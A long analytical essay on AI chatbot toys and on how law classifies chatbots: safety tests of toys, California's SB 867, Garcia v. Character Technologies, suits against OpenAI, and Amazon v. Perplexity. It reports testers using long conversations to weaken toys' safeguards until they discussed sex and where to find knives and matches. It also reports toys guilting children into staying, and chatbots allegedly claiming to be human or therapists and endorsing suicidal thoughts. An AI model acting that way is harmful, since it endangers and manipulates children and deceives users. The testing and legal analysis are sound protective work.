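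People judge playmates and babysitters by what they say to a child and whether the child changes for the worse. In a statement to NPR carried by Michigan Public (2025), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said that AI toys could create "false trust and friendship" and displace time with other people. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) applies a test from research on play, that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". By that test, a bear that leads the conversation may leave the child too little to invent.

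The important questions about a listening device are when it records, where the recordings go and who can access them. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, urged parents to remember that the toys are "recording devices" (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

A talking bear with strong seams, no lead and slow-burning fur would pass the first check whatever it said to children and wherever it sent their voices, because a laboratory can do most of the physical tests with the bear switched off. Those results stay valid as long as the factory makes the bear the same way. But the bear's conversation can change after the sale, and Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that a bear bought in November may be different by February.

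### Hello Barbie and My Friend Cayla

Toys could hold conversations before today's chatbots existed. In 2015 Mattel released Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded children when they held down its belt buckle. The doll sent the recording to the manufacturer's servers, where software chose the best reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. The doll could bring up something the child had mentioned weeks before. Mattel withdrew it after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

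People had written every line the doll could say, so Mattel could read them all before selling it. Critics had more reason to worry about the doll listening to children than about what it said. A modern chatbot composes a new reply each time, so nobody can read all its replies in advance, and the doll is a poor guide to what a newer toy might say. The doll is still a reasonable guide to the privacy risks, because the newer toys also send children's words to company servers.

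My Friend Cayla was a doll that connected by Bluetooth to a phone and answered questions with the help of the internet. The connection had no password, so a stranger nearby could use the doll to listen to a child or speak to one. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned it as a concealed surveillance device under a law prohibiting transmitters that looked like everyday objects and could secretly record people. The regulator did not need to show that Cayla was unsafe as a toy. The doll's appearance leads parents to think of toy safety, but it led the regulator to think of spying because it disguised the microphone.

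### How hard the testers pushed

For the 2025 survey, Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys and fully tested three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. Grok, a plush rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the chatbot of that name, was for ages 3 to 12. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, was for ages 5 to 10. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, came with no age range and used OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. Adult researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. The researchers also told the toys they were leaving, and examined the toys' privacy features and parental controls.

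Some of the worrying answers took no effort to get. When a researcher asked where to find knives, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised the user to ask an adult. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, told the user where to find matches and plastic bags. Kumma also explained how to light a match, though only after the researchers had switched it to a different AI model.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, or offer a little information and change the subject. The researchers then tried longer conversations, of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has acknowledged. In one, after talk of the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and ideas for a date, a researcher used the word "kink". Kumma explained it, listed varieties when asked and asked the user which sounded most fun. When the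 researchers asked more persistently in other conversations, Kumma described sexual practices in detail, including some they had not mentioned.

Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. They call the answers a sample and do not estimate how often a child would hear something similar. The tests are therefore good evidence that Kumma's safeguards could fail, but not of how likely a failure is.

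The three toys rank differently depending on which check is applied.

| Check | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playmate: sensitive topics | Refused most questions, even in long conversations | Refused most questions, and forgot each exchange almost at once | Discussed sex at length and said where to find knives, pills and matches |
| Playmate: when the user wanted to leave | Sometimes suggested another game | Sometimes objected, and once said it would feel "very sad" | Said goodbye and that it would be there later |
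| Listening device: when it recorded | Whenever it was on | After a wake phrase, and for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking | Only while the user pressed a button in its paw |
| Listening device: what the company said about data | It deletes audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days | It may keep biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years | The researchers found no policy |

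Kumma's conversations made it the worst playmate, but it had the safest way of listening. Grok gave guarded answers but recorded everything said nearby, and several times it joined in when the researchers were talking among themselves. A parent who read only about Kumma's conversations might choose Grok instead and put a microphone that is always on in the child's bedroom.

Parents would also have had trouble supervising the robot. Its app reported 19 minutes of use for a week in which the researchers had used the robot for over an hour. The researchers paid for a daily time limit, but it did not apply to the robot itself.

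### What the makers changed

OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its policies require companies using its models to keep minors safe. A day after the 2025 survey came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. When the bear went back on sale, PIRG found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches.

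PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's talking plastic bunny, made for children as young as three, again gave sexually explicit answers, although the company had promised a "rigorous" review after the toy failed a test in 2025. A plush panda from GoLabs also gave sexually explicit answers and listed ten places to look for knives. A robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode meant to prevent this.

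Miko 3 protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could now switch off its chatbot completely. Miko says it leads on safety, and points out that PIRG's 2026 survey found its safeguards the most consistent. In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio says it gets parents' consent before processing data and lets them delete it.

In November 2026, NBC News tested a plush cat from Contixo, advertised for "safe roleplay", and found that it described massacres and sexual violence in detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026).

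These results suggest that a company can fix a talking toy when someone exposes a fault, but that buyers cannot rely on the company to do so. FoloToy improved its bear without changing the fur or stuffing, so an inspector would have found no physical difference between the 2025 and 2026 versions.

### 27 per cent of answers, 4 per cent of parents

Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its researchers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, asking some prepared questions and otherwise playing freely. They judged 27 per cent of the toys' answers unsuitable for children, for reasons including self-harm, drugs and risky advice. The organisation advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and recommends caution for those aged 6 to 12.

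It contrasts the 27 per cent with a poll in which only 4 per cent of parents whose children used AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report. But the 27 per cent is a share of answers, while the 4 per cent is a share of parents. If 27 per cent of everyday answers were unsuitable, a child would have a 96 per cent chance of hearing at least one in the first ten (1 − 0.73¹⁰). Parents probably miss a lot, and a third of them were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate. But they are unlikely to miss nearly everything, so children's ordinary conversations are probably much milder than the testers'.

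The poll also found that 70 per cent of parents thought it extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn, while 22 per cent wanted a companion and 56 per cent did not. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) adds that 49 per cent of the 1,004 parents surveyed had bought such a toy or were considering one. Many parents, then, want something like a tutor. Yet Miko 3 came with a card addressed to "Dear best buddy", and Kumma introduced itself as the user's best AI friend.

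### Do children think the toy is alive?

Common Sense Media states that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people. Its own tests could not show this, because the testers were adults. Older experiments with robots suggest that the truth is more complicated.

In 2006 Peter Kahn and colleagues studied 80 preschool children who played with AIBO, Sony's robotic dog, and with a stuffed dog. When asked about the two, the children reasoned about them in similar ways, but they behaved differently towards them. They were more wary of the robot and more often tried to get a response from it, for example by offering it a ball. They more often mistreated the stuffed dog and more often made it move themselves. What children say about a toy may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat it.

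Kahn's team later had 90 children, aged 9, 12 and 15, spend time with Robovie, a talking humanoid robot. Most said afterwards that it had feelings and could be a friend, though most also thought it acceptable to buy and sell it. A hidden person controlled the robot, so it may have seemed more capable than any toy of the time. The children were well past the age at which Common Sense Media says the confusion ends. If they understood what a robot is, a child can apparently know that something is a machine and still befriend it.

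That affects children's privacy. In 2017 Emily McReynolds and colleagues at the University of Washington watched a small number of children play with Hello Barbie and a talking dinosaur, and found that the children often did not realise that anyone else could hear what they told the toy. A child who thinks of the bear as a friend has more reason to confide in it, so failing the playmate check can make failing the listening check worse. None of these studies used a toy with a modern chatbot, and none followed children for long enough to show whether such a friendship harms them.

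### California's SB 867

California responded with a temporary ban. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, the Senate passed it without opposition, and the governor approved it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell or exchange it, and offering one to a retailer. Families may keep the toys they have. The law counts as a toy any physical object "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. The word "marketed" matters because Common Sense Media found toys labelled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged 3 to 8. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

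SB 867 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from the state's existing law on companion apps. Under that definition, a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. Voice-controlled speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law therefore covers toys based on whether they act like playmates. It would not cover a bear that secretly recorded a child but never spoke, though privacy laws might. A company might also argue that a toy with no memory cannot sustain a relationship, and a court would then have to decide whether such a toy still meets the definition if it tells a child it will miss them.

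Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York followed in November with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children 12 and younger. The ban starts on 22 February 2027. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports that violations there can cost up to $15,000 a day.

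Supporters and opponents of SB 867 both compare talking toys to ordinary toys. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, argues that parents rely on toy safety laws and that the technology inside toys should meet the same standards. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from his office, he describes the ban as a pause while the state works out protections. Children Now, the advocacy group sponsoring the bill, likewise says the bill gives California time to set standards before the toys reach children.

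*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that California's toy laws set limits on specific hazards rather than prohibiting whole categories of product. SB 867 treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one without, so manufacturers lose their incentive to compete on safety. The paper also predicts that legislators will be no closer to rules in 2031 than they are now.

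In its March testimony, when the bill covered products for anyone under 18, it warned that the ban could include online tutoring tools. Legislators later lowered the age to 16 and limited the ban to physical products, which answers much of that complaint, but the objection about safeguards still stands. Padilla's best reply is that setting a limit requires a way to measure whether a toy meets it. Laboratories can measure lead in parts per million, but they have no accepted way to certify that a toy bear's conversation will stay suitable for an hour, or after its next software update.

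### What could settle the argument before 2031

Padilla's prediction that California will use the time to write standards is the easiest to check. The law does not require any agency to write them. If the state has published no draft by 2030, Reason Foundation will have been right that the ban only postponed the problem.

The two sides also disagree about whether manufacturers will make the toys safe if they can keep selling them. PIRG's two surveys cannot show a trend because they covered partly different toys. Testers could find out by buying toys each year in states without a ban and asking them all the same questions. Repeated failures like the bunny's would favour the ban, while steady improvement would favour Reason Foundation's position, unless companies were improving their toys to regain the Californian market.

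Showing that a toy is safe takes far more testing than showing that it is unsafe. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Those conversations would also have to resemble the ones children have with the toy. Software could play the child in most of them if researchers first recorded enough real play for it to imitate.

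Comparing children in California with children elsewhere would be less informative than it seems. Amazon removed many AI toys from its website in early December 2026 and requires sellers to get approval, so the toys are now harder to buy in other states too. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will stop selling them in California altogether once the ban begins. Californian children may also use chatbots on their parents' phones.

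A randomised trial would be better, and Miko's new off switch makes one fairly simple. Researchers could recruit families who already own the robot, turn the chatbot off in half of the homes for six months, and record how much the children play with others, how their language develops and whom they go to when upset. If the children with the chatbot on played less with other children, better content filters would not solve the problem, and the case for a ban that applies regardless of a toy's safeguards would be much stronger. If they did at least as well as the others, California would have banned some toys it could have regulated.

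## How the law turns a comparison into duties

Judges have to decide lawsuits without waiting for trials like these. If a parent sues over a chatbot, the judge has to choose which existing rules apply, often by asking what the chatbot most resembles among the things courts have dealt with before. The answer can determine what the company owed the child, what the parent must prove and whether the case can go ahead.

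### Why courts reason by analogy

*On Analogical Reasoning* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1993), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how judges reason by analogy. A judge compares the new case with an older one, looks for a principle that explains the older decision, and asks whether that principle covers the new case. In one of Sunstein's examples, the law already bars employers from firing someone for agreeing to serve on a jury. If the principle behind that rule is that employers may not punish workers for meeting their obligations to the courts, it also bars them from firing someone for refusing to commit perjury.

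Sunstein thought analogy suited judges because they have to reach decisions together despite deep disagreements. Two judges with different theories of why free speech matters can still agree that a pamphlet and a blog post deserve the same protection. But a judge must also find the principle behind the older decision, because a likeness alone doesn't justify anything. Bartha's first test for analogies in science is similar, except that a scientist needs to find a cause rather than a reason for a rule.

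Legal analogies are also harder to refute with evidence. An experiment could show that chatbots don't cause craving, but none could show that a chatbot isn't a product, because classifying something as a product in law is partly a decision about who should bear the cost of injuries.

### What each label brings

The table gives the usual American rules in simplified form.

| Label | Rule it brings | What an injured user has to show | Main obstacle |
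|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The maker pays for injuries from defects, often even if it was careful | A defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury | Courts generally do not count words and ideas as products |
| Service | The provider must take reasonable care | The provider was careless, and this caused the injury | The provider may have owed this user no duty |
| Speech | The First Amendment blocks most claims | The words fall within an exception, such as incitement to imminent violence | The exceptions are narrow |
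| Person | A person can owe duties and be responsible for breaking them | The person did wrong | Courts have not accepted software as a person |

Companies resist the product label because it subjects them to a well-developed and sometimes harsh body of law. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, notes that courts have awarded punitive damages against makers who knew of a danger and gave no warning. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission can also coordinate recalls of dangerous products.

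Even after a judge has decided that a chatbot is a product, comparisons can affect the verdict. A common test of a design is whether it performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT, rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But consumers' expectations depend on what they think ChatGPT is. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine may expect it to answer any question, while someone who thinks of it as a counsellor will expect it to notice a crisis.

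A 1991 case shows where courts have drawn the line between products and ideas. Two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared the charts to a compass. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from a photograph gives information in words, as the book did, but people rely on it for a specific technical result, as pilots rely on a chart.

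### Bookshops and publishers

Judges faced a similar choice in the early 1990s, when people began to sue online services over what appeared on them. In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled on a suit against CompuServe, which carried a newsletter accused of defaming a competitor. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. The judge compared the company to a library, bookshop or newsstand and ruled in its favor, because a bookseller is generally not liable for a defamatory book unless it knows, or has reason to know, what is in it.

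Four years later, a state court in New York considered a case against Prodigy, a rival service on which an anonymous user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words and had volunteers remove others. The judge therefore compared it to a newspaper, which is responsible for what it publishes.

Both comparisons were reasonable, but together they discouraged companies from removing anything, because a service that tried to clean up its message boards risked more liability than one that ignored them. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The new rule made it largely irrelevant whether Prodigy was more like a bookshop or a newspaper.

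Section 230 may not protect chatbot companies much, because a chatbot composes its own replies instead of passing on somebody else's words. Judges have therefore had to find comparisons again.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important chatbot ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision by a single trial judge in Orlando. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and spoke mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the chatbot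 caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They compared Character.AI's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have received constitutional protection. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia instead called the chatbot a parrot that produces predicted responses without understanding them.

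Conway wrote that the defendants rested their conclusion "primarily on analogy" and did little to develop that analogy. Her decision depended on how Character.AI resembled protected media, not on whether it did. The Supreme Court had protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. In 2024 it had said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The defendants had to show that similar reasoning applied to words a language model had strung together.

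Conway doubted that it did, and drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in the 2024 case. Barrett had asked whether a company that lets a language model decide which posts are hateful has still made an expressive choice, since no human chose what to remove. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation than to one in which a company carries out its own decision. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", so the defendants could raise the argument again.

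The video-game comparison could have been made more strongly, since Character.AI has characters and dialogue, and its users build plots with them. Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of her young male customers. If the right belongs to the listeners, it is less clear why a human speaker must have chosen the words, which leaves a tension in the ruling.

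FIRE, a civil liberties group, raised this kind of objection in a brief, arguing that the ruling broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, also believes that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. He thinks this may be the ultimate issue in such cases, because protection would probably defeat most claims, including those for negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. The argument over "product" matters less to companies than the argument over "speech", because a plaintiff can sue a careless company for negligence whether it sells a product or a service.

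### Design or content?

Conway had precedents on both sides of the product question. One court had rejected a product claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a player to stab someone, because the harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court had accepted a product claim against the taxi app Lyft, brought by a plaintiff whom a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff said that the app had distracted the driver, so the claim did not depend on any ideas the app expressed.

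Garcia complained about content, namely the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as saying "uhm". Conway treated this second group of complaints as matters of design. She held that Character.AI was a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from its ideas or expressions.

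This is a sensible way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot. Age checks are clearly design. Having a character regularly say that it loves the user is also a design decision, but one carried out entirely in words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Almost anything a chatbot says is possible only because of its design, so if that were always enough, the exception for ideas would cover very little.

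The Lyft comparison has the same weakness. The Lyft app could have distracted the driver just as much with different words, but the alleged defects in Character.AI did their harm through what the characters said. If the characters had talked to Sewell only about algebra, the lack of an age check would probably not have hurt him.

Conway also analyzed the duty of care by asking which earlier case was closer. A hospital has a duty to prevent a patient's suicide because it has custody of the patient, and Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, a rule from a 1992 case in which a trenching machine struck an underground power cable. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged such a risk, and that the company was in a position to control it.

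A company that encourages customers to think of its chatbot as a person may have to defend doing so in court, even if the judge rejects the comparison. A footnote in the ruling says that Character.AI is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights of its own, but Conway allowed Garcia's claim of deceptive trade practices to continue. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real, and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, Character.AI had marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive".

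The ruling has had limited legal effect, though Rinkerman notes that one journalist called it AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, no jury heard the evidence, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

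The argument has since moved to suits against OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, California judge Stephen Murphy (2026) ordered courts in February 2026 to handle a group of these suits together, including the Raines'. The proceeding's name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. According to the National Law Review, the original group had twelve cases, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July there were about two dozen cases and lawyers expected at least 50.

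OpenAI disputes what caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the suit, as Calvert summarises it, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times. Classifying ChatGPT as a product would not settle this dispute, because a plaintiff who proves a defect must still show that it caused the injury.

In another group of suits, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that chatbots are not liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, and that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. In September, OpenAI had also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

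Vandana Joshi, who is suing on behalf of one victim's estate, points out in her complaint, which Rinkerman describes, that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. She also makes claims that do not depend on that label, including negligence and negligent entrustment, which applies when someone hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. Joshi argues that because OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account, it entrusted ChatGPT to him, much as someone might lend a car to a drunk driver.

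Outside the legal claims, people often compare ChatGPT to an accomplice. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), from another of these suits, opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. The remark has no legal force, because ChatGPT can't be charged with anything, but it may influence how a jury or a legislature sees OpenAI. Uthmeier has since called for a law that would fine companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. He is also suing OpenAI on behalf of the state, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use that suit as a model, win or lose.

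As of early December 2026, no American appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. A federal judge let claims against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed, but the ruling was about whether the case overlapped too much with one in state court.

### A tool, but whose?

The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, has ruled in a case about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site, and sued when it did not. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A trial judge issued a temporary order against Perplexity in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit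 overturned it on 4 August.

Perplexity said that the Assistant was like Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited Amazon. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the site on its own, and quoted Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

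In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) found that neither of two earlier cases was a "perfect analogue". In one, a company was liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, but the court had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In the other, a browser extension was lawful, but it only recorded what users saw, whereas Perplexity's Assistant takes actions.

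Smith therefore turned to the wording of the law. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not itself have accessed Amazon's computers. The remaining question was whether Perplexity or the customer had used it to access them.

The court decided that it was the customer, mainly because the browser runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Smith added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation might make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping the Assistant get in.

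*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) describes the primary issue as whether the Assistant was a "person". The court had to settle that, but it could not have decided the case on that point alone, because when something is a tool rather than a person, a court must still determine who was using it. Perplexity won because the connection to Amazon ran through the customer's computer. Smith left open whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant, and whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as negligence law.

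A 2024 Canadian case put responsibility on the company instead. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

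The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The airline had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

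Neither decision treated software as a person, yet Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot and Perplexity, on the question of access, was not held responsible for its Assistant. Air Canada used the chatbot to inform customers, who couldn't control its replies. The Comet user decided what to buy and sent the Assistant into their own account to buy it. Calling software a tool rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. For a companion chatbot, that could be the company that trained it, the user who wrote the character or the user who talked to it.

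### Defining a companion

Legislators can avoid some of these arguments by writing a definition and attaching duties to it. Twelve American states have done this for companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| | Narrower definition | Broader definition |
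|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions | Any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| States | California, Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |

Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. California's toy ban uses the definition from the state's earlier law, SB 243. SB 243 exempts games only if the character sticks to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. New York's definition is more specific about behaviour and covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

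All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have procedures to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also protect minors, for example by limiting sexual content and rewards that encourage longer use. Several forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals. These rules fit different comparisons, so legislators did not have to choose just one. A duty to disclose makes sense if people may take the chatbot for a person, a crisis procedure if they use it as a therapist, and a limit on rewards if it resembles an addictive game.

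Connecticut's law comes closer than most states' laws to treating companion chatbots as hazardous products. Most states ask companies to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations with minors, but Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is *capable* of certain harmful interactions. This standard could be very strict, because persistent testers can often get a chatbot to misbehave.

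Definitions also create boundary problems. A student who confides in a homework chatbot every night may be using it as a companion, but a law may classify the chatbot by its intended purpose. The two-week trial of life without AI found social effects among people who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and a definition based on relationships could miss these effects. A broad definition would cover more of these cases, but would also require crisis procedures for chatbots that nobody confides in.

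Companies have a strong interest in where these boundaries fall. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in September that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Drafting help from companies is not necessarily improper, since they know how their products work and can point out unworkable rules. But an exemption can do more for a company than winning a lawsuit, because a judge who rejects a comparison decides one case and has to give reasons, while a few words in a definition can exempt a whole category of product before anyone has complained about it.

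A statute can also settle the product question directly. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. But an ordinary statute can't decide whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If courts decide that it does, companies could also invoke the amendment to challenge parts of the state laws.

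### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has already defined software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws. It covers AI systems whether they run on a phone or on a company's servers, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and can claim for medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as physical injury.

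The directive also addresses some ways software differs from a kettle. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update if it still controls the product. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

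Yet the problem from Garcia returns in the directive's explanatory text, which says that information is not a product and gives the contents of e-books as an example. The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would compare the advice to the newspaper column, while the patient would compare the chatbot to a medical device that had displayed the wrong dose.

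## Ways to choose and check a comparison

The maker of that chatbot and the injured patient would each pick the comparison that suited their case. People who want an accurate answer need a way to avoid doing the same. Historians and forecasters have designed procedures for this, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared medical devices by formal comparison since 1976.

### Known, unclear and presumed

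Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course on the uses of history to legislators, ambassadors and military officers. According to The New York Review of Books, they found that their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used analogies to support decisions they already thought right. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they proposed that officials write two lists before discussing what to do. The first separates what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what people presume. If somebody then offers a historical analogy, the second sets out the similarities and differences between the past situation and the present one.

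In the summer of 1979, for example, satellite photographs confirmed a rumour that Soviet troops were in Cuba. Politicians presumed that the troops had recently arrived, and the row helped to stop the Senate from ratifying President Carter's arms treaty. In fact the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962. On Neustadt and May's list, their presence would have gone under "known" and their date of arrival under "unclear", and somebody might have thought to ask an official who had served in 1962. A parent could make the same list about a chatbot. The parent may know that a teenager talks to it for two hours every evening, be unclear about what he used to do with those hours, and only presume that he spent them with friends.

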